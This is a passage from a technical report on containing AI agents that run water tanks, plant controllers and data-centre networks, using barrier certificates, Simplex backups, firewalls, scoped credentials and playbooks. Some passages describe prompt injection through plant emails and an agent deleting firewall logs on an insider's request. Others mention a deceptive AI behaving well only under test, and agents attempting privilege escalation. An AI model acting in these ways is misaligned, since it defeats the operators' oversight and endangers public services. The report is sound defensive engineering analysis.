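A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 metres. The engineer adds the distance a person might walk towards it in the meantime, and can check the result on the floor with a tape measure. (A robot with hands needs further checks, because it can do harm while standing still.)

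For an agent that runs equipment over a network, the engineer has to show that the process stays within its limits, for example that a tank does not overflow or a hospital ward does not get cold. This must hold even when commands arrive late or not at all, a sensor gives a false reading, or another controller writes to the same equipment. Unlike a robot, which has its brakes on board, a networked agent may need a remote valve to stop the process and be unable to reach it because the connection has failed.

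### Invariants, hybrid systems and barrier certificates

An invariant is a condition that, once true, stays true whatever the system does next. "The water is below the rim" is not an invariant by itself, because if the water is one millimetre below the rim and the inlet valve is open, the condition will be false within a second. A useful invariant also has to allow for how fast the water rises and how long the rise takes to stop.

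A computer-controlled tank is a hybrid system, which combines continuous change with sudden jumps. The level rises smoothly, but a new setpoint, a lost message or a valve command changes the system's state instantly. A proof has to show that the invariant holds through both kinds of change.

A barrier certificate is a mathematical function that proves a system can't reach an unsafe state. Its value is zero or more in every permitted starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and nothing the system can do takes the value from zero or more to negative. An engineer who finds such a function doesn't have to simulate every possible future.

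### A tank with a local cut-off

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 10 m² and fills at up to 0.05 m³ per second, so the water rises by up to 5 mm per second. A local controller checks the level every 2 seconds and the inlet valve takes 10 seconds to close, so up to 12 seconds can pass between the water reaching the cut-off level and the flow stopping. The water can rise 60 mm in that time, so the cut-off must be at least that far below the rim.

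The barrier certificate for this tank is short:

B = d − 0.005 × s

Here d is the distance in metres from the water to the rim, and s is the longest time in seconds that the valve could still take to shut.

1. Before the water reaches the cut-off level, d is at least 0.06 and s is 12, so B is zero or more.
2. Once the water passes that level, d shrinks by at most 0.005 each second. But s also shrinks by one second, which adds 0.005 to B. B therefore cannot fall.
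3. When the valve is shut, no more water comes in.
4. The valve may open again only when the water is back below the cut-off level. That jump resets s to 12, but d is again at least 0.06, so B is still zero or more.

Since s is never negative, B ≥ 0 means that d ≥ 0, and the tank never overflows.

The proof assumes that the inflow never exceeds 0.05 m³ per second, that the level sensor is right and that the valve works. A larger margin is enough to handle some failures of these assumptions. If the sensor can read 2 cm too low, the cut-off has to be 2 cm lower. If another controller can open a second inlet of the same size, the water can rise twice as fast, so the margin has to double to 0.12 metres, provided the cut-off closes both inlets. But no margin is enough if the sensor can stick, or if another controller can reopen the valve after the cut-off has closed it. The engineer then needs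 a separate float switch to guard against a stuck sensor, or a cut-off that overrides all other commands to keep the valve closed.

If there is no local cut-off, and an agent has to send the command to close the valve over a network that can fail for five minutes, the water can rise 300 × 5 mm = 1.5 metres during the failure. Adding the original 0.06 metres for detection and closing brings the margin to 1.56 metres. In a tank two metres deep, the agent could safely use only the bottom 44 cm.

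A local cut-off therefore adds 1.5 metres of usable depth, or 15 m³ of water. It also means the proof no longer depends on the network. If the connection fails for an hour, the local cut-off still needs 0.06 metres, while the remote one would need more than 18. The proof holds even if the agent is clever, slow or under an intruder's control, as long as it cannot change the cut-off.

A cheaper option is a timer that closes the valve after, say, ten seconds without a message from the agent. The margin is then (10 + 12) × 5 mm = 0.11 metres. But the timer reacts only to missing messages, so it won't close the valve if the agent keeps sending the wrong command.

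### A simple controller that takes over

The cut-off is a very small example of the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) offered this design as an alternative to writing the same software in several different ways, and questioned the common belief that doing so makes a system robust. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

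University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's, gives the usual formula for the chance that a system runs for a time t without failing:

R(t) = e^(−λt)

If a complex controller has a constant failure rate and fails once in 1,000 hours on average, its chance of running for a 30-day month without a failure is e^(−0.72), or 49%. For a simple controller that fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance is 99.3%. In a Simplex system, a failure of the complex controller reduces performance but does not compromise safety, provided that the simple controller takes over in time.

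Some software can check a finished result before using it. For example, a program can confirm that a list is in order and, if it isn't, sort it again with a slower, verified method. A valve command is harder to judge by itself because its effect depends on how full the tank is, so Simplex checks which states the process could reach next.

Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the process safe. A monitor checks the process every Δ seconds. If it leaves the complex controller in charge, it cannot intervene until the next check, and it should assume the worst about what that controller will do until then. The condition for leaving it in charge is:

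every state the process could reach within Δ seconds is in R

In the tank, the simple controller just closes the valve. This takes 10 seconds, and the water can rise 0.05 metres in that time, so R is every state with d ≥ 0.05. The monitor checks every 2 seconds, and the water can rise another 0.01 metres between checks. The agent may therefore stay in charge only if d − 0.01 ≥ 0.05, which gives the same cut-off level as before, d ≥ 0.06.

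The agent can give any number of bad commands as long as the system can still recover from them. Switching only when the water reaches the rim would be too late.

Simplex depends on having a simple controller that can keep the process safe. For a tank, closing the valve is enough. A plant that heats a town cannot shut down in winter, so its backup has to keep the burners running at a fixed setting. Google's cooling software also had a backup, which used conventional control rules. But an agent that sends emails has no comparable fallback, because a backup controller cannot recall a message that someone has already read.

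### Where a language model can sit in the loop

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, surveyed the ways in which engineers combine language models with control systems. They sort them into three categories:

| The model's role | What it does | Guarantee that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Design time | Writes control code or a specification, which conventional tools verify before anyone uses it | Strong |
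| Supervisory | Changes setpoints, limits or operating modes while a verified controller runs the process | The inner loop stays stable |
| Dominant | Plans and chooses the actions itself | Weak, mostly based on tests |

LLM4PLC, which generates verified programs for industrial controllers, is an example of design-time use. RT-2, which turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements, is in the dominant category and has essentially no formal guarantee. Du and Chan conclude that the more tightly a model is coupled to the fast control loop, the weaker the guarantee. Most of the building agents described earlier are supervisory, while the laboratory agents that directly set the power of two heaters were in the dominant category.

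"Stable" here means only that the controller settles close to its setpoint and doesn't swing ever more wildly around it. If a supervisory agent sets a care home to 14 °C, a stable controller will hold it at 14 °C, even though that is too cold for the residents. The guarantee in the middle row covers the controller's behaviour but not the agent's choice, so someone also has to limit which setpoints the agent may choose. Du and Chan add that researchers have hardly analysed whether a plant stays stable when a model keeps switching its operating mode.

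They also show that engineers can treat many of a language model's faults as familiar network faults. The time the model takes to answer acts like a transmission delay. A failed call acts like a lost message, and the controller keeps its previous setting. This is harmless if that setting is safe for as long as the failure lasts, as with a room set to 21 °C, but if the last command opened the tank's inlet, the inlet stays open and the tank floods.

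A wrong but plausible answer is harder to deal with. Du and Chan treat it as a disturbance, like a gust of wind on an aircraft. If the model's error is at most ε, and the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of error, the disturbance is at most L × ε, and a robust controller can absorb it. But nobody has a general bound on a language model's error, and a model can sound confident when it is wrong. They consider this the most important open theoretical problem in the field, and they call their own stability result a design template, not a theorem.

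A filter between the model and the equipment can supply the missing bound. If the right setpoint is 21 °C and the filter accepts only values from 18 to 24, the error can't exceed 3 degrees, even if the model writes 210. More refined filters use a control barrier function, which limits a command more tightly as the process gets closer to danger. In the tank, one such rule would be:

rate of rise ≤ 0.01 × distance below the cut-off level

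When the water is a metre below the cut-off level, the rule allows 10 mm per second, more than the inlet can deliver, so the agent can do as it likes. At 0.25 metres the rule allows 2.5 mm per second, or half the full flow, and at the cut-off level it allows nothing. The filter changes the agent's command only as much as the rule requires. (This simple version assumes that the valve responds at once. A slow valve needs the extra margin worked out above.)

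### Simulating an action before carrying it out

Engineers can simulate each proposed action and carry it out only if the result looks safe, instead of fixing a rule in advance. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, using data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant for security research. They aimed to keep the level in one tank below 1,000 mm.

The forecasting model TimesFM predicts the level for the next 24 time steps. If the forecast exceeds the limit, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three plans, each with a drain rate and a duration. For each plan, the program lowers the forecast by the drain rate multiplied by the number of steps the drain has been open. It then chooses the plan with the lowest predicted peak, or does nothing if no plan improves on the original forecast. A full cycle takes 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, which is fast enough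 for most tanks.

Gopali and colleagues ran 15 trials with simulated attacks and report that the system prevented five breaches (33%), compared with four and two for versions that used older types of forecasting model. However, the system's forecasting model, TimesFM, predicted only eight breaches, and the system prevented five of those. The version with four successes predicted only four breaches and prevented all of them. Since each version made its own forecasts, these counts don't show which would protect a tank best.

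The more serious weakness is that no water moved in any of these trials. A breach counted as "prevented" if the forecast, after the straight-line correction, stayed below the limit. The program used the same model to choose the plan and to judge whether it had worked, so an error in the model would affect both.

The correction also makes any drain look helpful, because subtracting water from a forecast always lowers it. The simulation can rank plans to drain the tank, but it can't show that one of them would do harm, for instance by flooding the next tank. The language model sometimes proposed adding water to a tank that was about to overflow, and the system never carried out such a plan. But the system's existing rule that refuses positive values is enough to catch that mistake.

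False sensor readings are a further problem. Gopali and colleagues describe one of their three attack patterns as a slow bias in the sensor and another as random corruption of its readings. In a real plant, the water might not have risen under such an attack, and the system would then drain a tank that was not too full. Two of the five "prevented" breaches involved these types of attack.

They acknowledge that their correction is much simpler than a proper plant simulator and leaves out effects such as sensor lag. A better simulator would reduce the errors, but the engineer would still have to find out how large the remaining ones are and leave a margin for them.

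### Two permitted calls that cause an overflow

An agent can also break a limit through a series of calls that are each within the rules. Suppose the water in the example tank is 0.9 metres below the rim, and the rules allow any single operation to run the inlet for up to 100 seconds. At 5 mm per second, that raises the water by 0.5 metres. The agent makes two tool calls:

1. Fill the tank for 100 seconds, to prepare for the morning's demand.
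2. Flush the supply pipe for 100 seconds. The flushing water also ends up in the tank.

Checking each call separately would allow both, because neither exceeds 100 seconds. Together they would raise the water by 1.0 metre, and the tank would overflow unless a cut-off stopped the water first.

A check on state calculates the water level that each call would produce. After the first call, the water is 0.4 metres below the rim. The second would raise it by 0.5 metres, so the check blocks the call or shortens it to (0.4 − 0.06) / 0.005 = 68 seconds. The check works whatever the order of the calls, and even though the second call's name does not mention filling. A daily allowance of 8 m³ would also have stopped the second call, but it would keep blocking the agent after the town had used the water and the tank was low again.

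The tank's state can change between the check and the action. If another controller opens a second inlet after the check, the calculation is out of date. The check therefore works best in the local controller that receives every command for the tank.

Engineers can write limits on the order of events in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". One rule might be that an agent may not cancel an alarm until a person has confirmed that the room is safe. Du and Chan describe a "safety chip" that translates a user's rules into temporal logic and blocks any action that would break them.

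When an agent has few possible actions, another option is to list the ones that conflict. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) let language models propose combinations of ten network defences, such as blacklists and permission controls. A conventional program then checks each combination against a table of conflicts and the available computing power, memory, time and energy. The system never activated a conflicting combination in runs of 500 and 1,000 decisions.

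That perfect score follows from the design, because the program can't activate anything that the table forbids. Jamshidi and colleagues assume that the table is correct, but it could be wrong. Ten defences make only 45 pairs, which a person can review. In the tank, however, filling and flushing conflict only when the water is high, so a fixed table would either forbid the combination when it is harmless or allow it when it is dangerous.

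Checks on state work only if they cover the relevant state. In the earlier vaccine store example, three people each received one request, and no single system recorded all three requests.

### Dry runs, resets and undo

Software developers can copy a database, run an agent's commands on the copy and see exactly what changes, an advantage that plant engineers mostly lack. The live run will give the same result if nobody alters the live data in the meantime and the commands don't depend on anything outside the database. After a failed test, developers can start again with a fresh copy. Many databases also let them group commands into a transaction and cancel the whole group, which leaves every record as it was.

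A plant can't be copied in this way. A simulator represents the plant's pipes and pumps with equations and measurements, and both can be slightly wrong. In the tank example, the check allowed a flush of 68 seconds because it used the true maximum rise of 5 mm per second. If it had used a simulator's estimate of 4 mm per second, it would have allowed 0.34 / 0.004 = 85 seconds. The real tank would have overflowed after 80 seconds, before the valve began to close.

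Resetting or undoing an action also restores the earlier state only approximately. An operator can pump the tank back to its old level, but the spilled water has already soaked the floor, and a pump that has run dry may never work as well as before.

Software actions can't always be undone exactly either. The Swedish television producers lost their edited season, and nobody can reliably take back an email or a payment to a fraudster. Dry runs and undo are exact when one party controls everything the action affects and has a complete copy of it. This is often true in software and almost never true in physical plants.

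Engineers can sometimes do without an accurate prediction. The proof for the local cut-off needs only an upper limit on the inflow, not a calculation of where the water will be. It still holds if the real inflow is half that limit or changes from minute to minute below it.

### The case for proof-based safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes to extend this kind of reasoning to powerful AI systems in general. It calls for three components:

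- a world model, which describes what the AI's actions would cause
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it does not

For the tank, the world model is the maximum rate at which the water rises and the time the valve takes to close. The specification is that the water stays below the rim, and the barrier certificate is the proof that the verifier checks.

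Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone are not enough for dangerous systems. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only under the same conditions, and these may change if other drivers become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. A deceptive AI could also recognise a test and behave well only then. They compare the situation with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

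The components are hard to build, as their proponents admit. Neither "harm" nor "cause" has an easy formal definition. Engineers can write a world model by hand for a controlled setting, but perhaps not for an economy or an ecosystem. People are especially hard to model, and a model of their behaviour that is both accurate and understandable may be impossible. One suggestion is to let the model include everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. For the tank, that could mean assuming that someone may open the second inlet at any moment, which doubles the margin. But if the assumption is too broad, for example if it also allows for someone filling the tank with a fire hose, nobody can prove that the level will stay below the rim.

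### The critics' case

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that a proof applies to symbols and not to the world. In one of its examples, engineers on the Mars rover Perseverance used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. This did not guarantee a safe landing, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

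Dickson also points out that a proof about the physical world needs accurate data on the starting conditions, which may be harder to get than the model itself. For example, predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require a detailed simulation of a human body, which is far beyond present science.

These objections are stronger for some agents than for others. A virus in a human body is about as hard to model as anything, whereas modeling the tank takes only three numbers and a level sensor. Many stationary agents work in places that engineers designed and documented, so they are better candidates for proof than a chatbot or a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. Proof is harder when the limits concern people. A proof that the temperature sensor in a hospital ward will read between 20 and 24 °C doesn't show that a patient beside a draughty window will be warm enough. The managers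 of the chiller plants described earlier found it very difficult to list every constraint in advance, and a verifier can't check any they left out.

Dickson says the advocates expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that this is unfair because the approach requires only a known limit on the probability of harm. The correction is fair, but the limit still depends on the world model. If the inflow can exceed the assumed maximum, a calculated overflow risk of one in a million is wrong, as a guarantee of zero would be.

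*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the 2024 paper, counts Dickson's essay among the two most substantive critiques. A commenter on that reply calls it "risible" to claim that anyone could produce useful models that reliably err on the safe side. The commenter likes the plan to monitor systems while they run, but thinks monitoring would be pointless if safety were really guaranteed.

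The tank is a very small counterexample to both claims. Its model is conservative, yet nearly the whole tank remains usable. Monitoring also makes sense, because the proof holds only while the inflow stays below 0.05 m³ per second, and the operator can install a flow meter that raises an alarm if the inflow reaches that limit. No one yet knows whether the same can be done for a hospital or a city.

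### Safeguarded AI at the end of 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. Another aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

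ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that it has since cancelled the programme's work on specialised AI models because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA put the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, it then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and moved the programme's main focus to cybersecurity. The existing projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end.

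*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current thesis by its new director, Ammann, dates from May 2026 and gives the end of 2027 as the closing date. It keeps physical systems as a later goal, using the Simplex design, in which engineers certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. Ammann also recognises that agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

Proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that an AI agent called Aristotle fixed bugs in a software library for arithmetic with large numbers and proved that a faster version gives the same results as the original. This helps most when the thing to verify is a program, because the code exactly describes what the engineer wants to check. A proof doesn't establish physical facts, such as how fast a real tank fills.

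Ammann's view on this point is close to the critics'. According to the thesis, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. ARIA's leading idea for a first demonstration, in late 2025, was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Such a firewall could keep an intruder from reaching a pump's controller, but it would not stop an authorised agent from overfilling a tank.

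## Containing an agent that has no body to fence in

Factories mostly use fences to contain robot arms, according to ISHN, a trade magazine on workplace safety. Opening the guard door triggers a switch that cuts the robot's power, and light curtains or pressure-sensitive mats detect people who come close. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* adds that removing a safeguard must stop the machine, and that putting the safeguard back must not restart the machine automatically.

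These safeguards work because the robot, its motors and the danger are all in one place. An agent that runs equipment over a network needs something else in place of each:

| Robot safeguard | Why it fails for a networked agent | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | The harm happens far from the agent's server | A list of every channel in and out, with a control on each |
| Emergency stop | Stopping the equipment may itself cause harm | A way to cut off the agent while the process keeps running |
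| Power cut | The equipment keeps following the last command it received | Known safe settings and another controller that can take over |

### The list of channels

A channel is any route by which commands leave the agent or information enters it. Incoming information matters because a prompt injection in it can cause the agent to issue a command. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that manage networks and computer systems, also treats the interface as central: what the model may observe, which tools it may call and how the surrounding software stops unsafe actions.

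Suppose an agent advises the operators of a plant that supplies a town with water. It runs on a server in the company's office network and recommends when to run the pumps. At night, when only one operator is on duty, it may also change the target level of the storage tank. It has six channels:

| Channel | Direction | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plant readings | In | A faulty sensor misleads the agent |
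| Maintenance notes and suppliers' emails | In | Someone plants a prompt injection |
| Software updates | In | A bad update changes how the agent behaves |
| Tank setpoint | Out | The town's reserve of water runs low |
| Work orders to contractors | Out | A contractor shuts down the wrong pump |
| Recommendations to the operator | Out | The operator follows bad advice |

A real list of channels would be longer, and some are easy to miss. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, warns that an unsecured radio link may not appear on any network diagram.

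### Six measures at the water plant

Engineers can divide the plant's network into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and allow traffic between zones only along controlled paths. A firewall between the office and the plant can inspect each message, letting through requests to read the tank's level and blocking requests to change the chlorine dose. An intruder who takes over the agent's server then can't easily reach the rest of the plant. But staff have to know every legitimate connection and update the rules whenever equipment changes. The firewall also has to decrypt any encrypted messages it inspects, which makes it a valuable target. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls separation that exists only as settings on shared network equipment "minimally effective" and accepts it only as an interim step.

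The company can send out the plant's readings through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. The readings go to a copy of the plant's archive, and the agent reads the copy. Nothing can come back along that link, even if someone misconfigures it. An ordinary connection started by the plant is weaker, because replies can usually travel back along it. A diode guarantees only the direction of the data, as NCSC points out, so it won't correct a false reading. It also blocks the confirmations that many protocols expect, and a badly installed diode can disrupt operations.

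A diode on every link would also stop the agent from changing the tank setpoint. If the company wants to keep the night-time adjustments, it has to leave one narrow path into the plant. The diodes then protect less, but staff have only that path to guard and can unplug it without losing the readings.

On that path, the agent should have the smallest permission that does the job, for as short a time as possible. Its credential might let it change only the tank setpoint, only to values between 60% and 85%, and expire after ten minutes. With one such credential a night, the agent has write access for 61 hours a year instead of 8,760, and someone who steals a credential can rarely use it. However, an agent that has followed a prompt injection can still misuse a valid credential during those ten minutes, which is the confused deputy problem. The system that issues the credentials also adds a point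 of failure.

Early tools commonly have much simpler controls. *IndustriConnect* (2026), a set of adapters that link AI assistants to industrial protocols, has an on/off setting for writes, and every tool call runs with the adapter's full privileges. Its developers acknowledge that this setting is not authentication, and recommend separate permissions for each tool and human approval for safety-critical writes. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) mentions a stricter system at a physics laboratory, where each authorisation covers a single operation and a person issues it by hand if the operation is sensitive.

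A rate limit caps how often or how far the agent may change something. If the tank setpoint may move by at most 5 percentage points a night, lowering it from 80% to 60% takes four nights, and the day staff have three chances to notice before it gets there. The limit has to apply to the tank rather than to each agent, because five agents with separate limits could together move the setpoint by 25 points a night. A rate limit also slows urgent changes, such as those needed after firefighters have drawn heavily on the tank, so the operator needs a way to override it. It does not help when a single action can cause harm, such as a work order to shut down the wrong pump.

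An independent hardware interlock, such as the float switch described earlier, works even if every software limit fails. However, the company has to test the switch regularly, and a stuck one can stop a healthy pump. The agent in *Agent-authored deposition recipes*, which runs a machine that coats X-ray mirrors, has a related but less independent protection. The control software applies the same interlocks to the agent's calls as to the operators' panels. The researchers have not tested this safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it. The layer also has no model of the coating process, so it protects the machine but can't tell whether a recipe will produce a good mirror. Similarly, the float switch prevents a flood but doesn't ensure that the town has enough water.

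The last measure is manual fallback. Staff turn a switch on the local panel so that the controller stops accepting network commands, then run the pumps by hand. This removes the agent from control even before anyone knows what has gone wrong, but it requires people on site. If one operator looks after eight pumping stations 20 minutes apart and starts at the first, reaching the last takes at least two hours and 20 minutes.

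### The channels that stay open

With all six measures in place, the agent's channels look like this:

| Channel | What remains |
|---|---|
| Plant readings | Open, including to false readings |
| Maintenance notes and suppliers' emails | Open, because the agent needs them to do its job |
| Software updates | Closed except when staff install an update they have checked |
| Tank setpoint | Open between 60% and 85%, by up to 5 points a night |
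| Work orders to contractors | Open unless a person approves each one |
| Recommendations to the operator | Open |

The agent's recommendations are the largest gap. The operator is allowed to change the chlorine dose, stop the pumps or set the tank to 20%, so the agent can cause any of these if the operator follows its advice. The firewall, the credential and the rate limit don't apply, because the commands come from the operator. Of the six measures, only the interlocks still apply, since they act on the equipment no matter who gives the command.

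An instruction injected into a maintenance note can also reach the operator through the agent. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a language model should never have authority to execute actions in a plant, but still treats prompt injection as a credible threat once the model reads the plant's text.

The agent's advice should therefore be easy to check. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes an assistant that engineers at two gas power plants use to investigate alarms and unplanned shutdowns. The model runs on a single server on site because the plants' policies don't allow data to leave. It reads the alarm system and the archive but can't write to the control system. The assistant shows which conditions could have triggered a protection signal, and the engineers then have to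 check the plant's measurements to find out which one did. An operator who is told only to restart pump 2 has to decide whether to do it without seeing the reasons.

CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. At the water plant, the operator could read a tank gauge that isn't connected to the network.

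### What the agencies recommend

The same guidance, from December 2025, supports several of the measures above. It favors designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no standing access to the plant, with one-way transfer where data has to go to business networks. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety, delays, and the risk that problems escalate before anyone notices them. Any process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should decide in advance what level of poor performance triggers that return. The guidance also warns that language models can make up plausible but false information and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT.

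That warning is sensible but hard to apply, because a decision may become a safety decision only later. For example, keeping a water tank 60% full instead of 80% saves some pumping on most nights, but it leaves the fire brigade with less water on the night of a large fire.

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US followed with guidance on AI agents in general, which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It calls for controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. Credentials should expire when the job is done, and the system should check permissions at every request, since an approval given at start-up may be out of date. Designers or operators, not the agent,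 should decide which actions need human approval.

One of its examples is an agent that installs security patches and has permission to write to every file. When a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", it does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and running agents where they can't write to logs. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended live monitoring and ways to interrupt or halt an agent.

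Taken literally, the low-risk rule would exclude the tank setpoint, and probably many agents that companies already use. The guidance notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support "mission-critical capabilities". It also says agents should stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. That works well for an invoice, which can wait until morning, but a pump may need a decision at 3 a.m. The guidance doesn't estimate how much any of its measures would reduce incidents, so it is better evidence of what the agencies consider prudent than of what works.

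### Agents that can only call fixed procedures

Operators can let an agent act without giving it free control by listing the permitted actions beforehand. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) proposes a catalogue of such actions for automated cyber defences in industrial plants. Each entry states which equipment the action affects, how long it may last, who must approve it and how to reverse it. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is specific enough to include, whereas "Block suspicious traffic" leaves open which traffic to block and for how long. A separate safety shield would block any action that breaks a hard rule, such as an unauthorised change to a safety system.

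*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft has used a similar design to control more than 20 AI agents that help run the networks of hundreds of data centres. The agents can read information about the core systems and network devices but can't write to them, though they can write to some monitoring and office tools. An agent that finds a fault has to call a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. The riskiest changes need approval from several people, and an agent can't start that process.

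Every request also passes through five levels of checks, covering access to the platform, the tool, the function within the tool, the values the agent passes to it, and the circumstances. For example, a rule may let an agent look up devices but not change them, or act on at most ten devices and only during an incident. The agent acts on behalf of a particular person and can never do more than that person could.

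Over eight months, the system recorded no unauthorised writes. It blocked all 47 privilege-escalation attempts it detected and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, which would be one or two a day at 450 agent operations a day. Malik and colleagues report that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permitted set because the models hallucinated capabilities they didn't have. A system that allowed everything not expressly forbidden would have let some of these attempts through.

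These results are good evidence that the rules can be enforced at scale without much inconvenience, but weaker evidence of safety. "Unauthorised" means against the rules, so a harmful playbook call that the rules allow would not be counted. The count of 47 also includes only the attempts the system detected. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the person an agent acts for must be logged in, which is awkward at night, and that the rules don't fully cover cases where one agent relies on another's output.

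At the water plant, a playbook might refill the tank to 80%. The agent would choose when to run it but could not change its steps. Playbooks that are safe individually could still do harm together, as with the fill and flush commands described earlier, so each should check the plant's state before it acts.

### When there is no harmless off position

A robot arm that loses power usually stops in a safe state, but many processes that stationary agents run have no safe state, or have one that lasts only a few hours.

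In hospitals, for example, fans keep the air pressure in an isolation room below that of the corridor, so that air flows into the room and germs stay inside. Rooms for patients with weak immune systems are the opposite. If all the fans stop, both protections disappear. Guideline Central's *Environmental Infection Control in Healthcare-Facilities*, which reproduces US infection-control guidelines, advises hospitals to avoid shutting down the whole ventilation system at once and to install fixed backup ventilation for critical rooms where feasible. A power grid can tolerate even less of a pause, because generation has to match demand continuously.

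The water plant can stop for a while. If its tank holds 6,000 m³ and the town uses 500 m³ an hour, a tank that is 85% full lasts 10.2 hours without pumping, and one that is 60% full lasts 7.2. The lowest setpoint the agent may choose therefore determines how long staff have to restore the pumps. The company should set that limit according to how long staff need to take over.

Switching off the agent is different from switching off the pumps, but it can also leave a problem behind. The controllers will hold the agent's last setpoint, even if that setpoint was the reason for stopping it. To stop the agent safely, the staff need to:

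1. Block its path to the controllers and cancel its credentials.
2. Replace its last setpoint with a value they chose in advance.
3. Hand control to a conventional program or to people at the local panels.
4. Look for anything it set in motion elsewhere, such as a work order that a contractor is about to carry out.

The third step works only if the replacement is ready. It serves as the simple controller in the Simplex design. The staff should test it on the real plant, because a program that nobody has run for two years may still contain settings for a pump the company no longer uses.

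Government advice on cyberattacks also aims to keep services running. In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to prepare infrastructure operators to disconnect from other networks. The American Hospital Association (2026) explains that isolation could let essential services continue instead of shutting down completely. SecurityWeek reports that operators should be able to work in isolation for weeks or months. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA also advises them to practise replacing damaged systems and switching to manual control in case isolation fails.

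The Australian Signals Directorate's guide to CI Fortify describes how an imaginary electricity company could isolate its vital systems in stages. The company first blocks remote access from employees' homes, then from its own offices, and then cuts every link between office and plant. It next cuts the less important links between plants and finally isolates the vital systems completely. The guide recommends testing all vital systems together, because testing just one may not reveal everything they depend on, such as a shared login service. Isolation also creates risks, because systems miss security updates, outside experts see less of what is happening, and staff carry data in on portable drives that may be infected.

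Whether isolation also cuts off the agent depends on where the agent runs. The water plant's agent is on the office network, so the third step would cut it off. An agent on a server inside the plant, like the assistant at the two gas power plants, would stay connected to the plant even if the plant were completely isolated. That assistant can't write to anything, but an agent with write access would need its own cut-off.

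### Operators who rarely operate

A manual fallback depends on people who can still run the plant. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Staff used such skills to keep the heating on after the attack on the Polish heat and power plant described earlier.

Experience fades quickly when failures are rare. If the agent fails once every two years and the plant has five shift crews, each crew will take over in a real emergency about once in ten years, and many operators would face their first one with no practice.

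Regular drills are the obvious remedy, though they reduce the agent's savings. If each of the five crews runs one shift a month by hand, that is five of the month's 90 shifts, at three shifts a day. An agent that cuts the energy used for pumping by 10% would then cut it by about 9.4%. That seems a small loss to protect a town's water supply, but a company that reduced its staff when it introduced the agent may not have enough people for the drills.

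The CISA guidance notes that keeping humans involved in decisions also keeps them in training, but this is true only if they make the decisions themselves. An operator who approves 200 recommendations without working through any of them doesn't practice making those decisions. For at least some decisions, the operator could choose a setting before seeing the agent's recommendation and then compare the two.

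### Dubber and Lazar on military cyber agents

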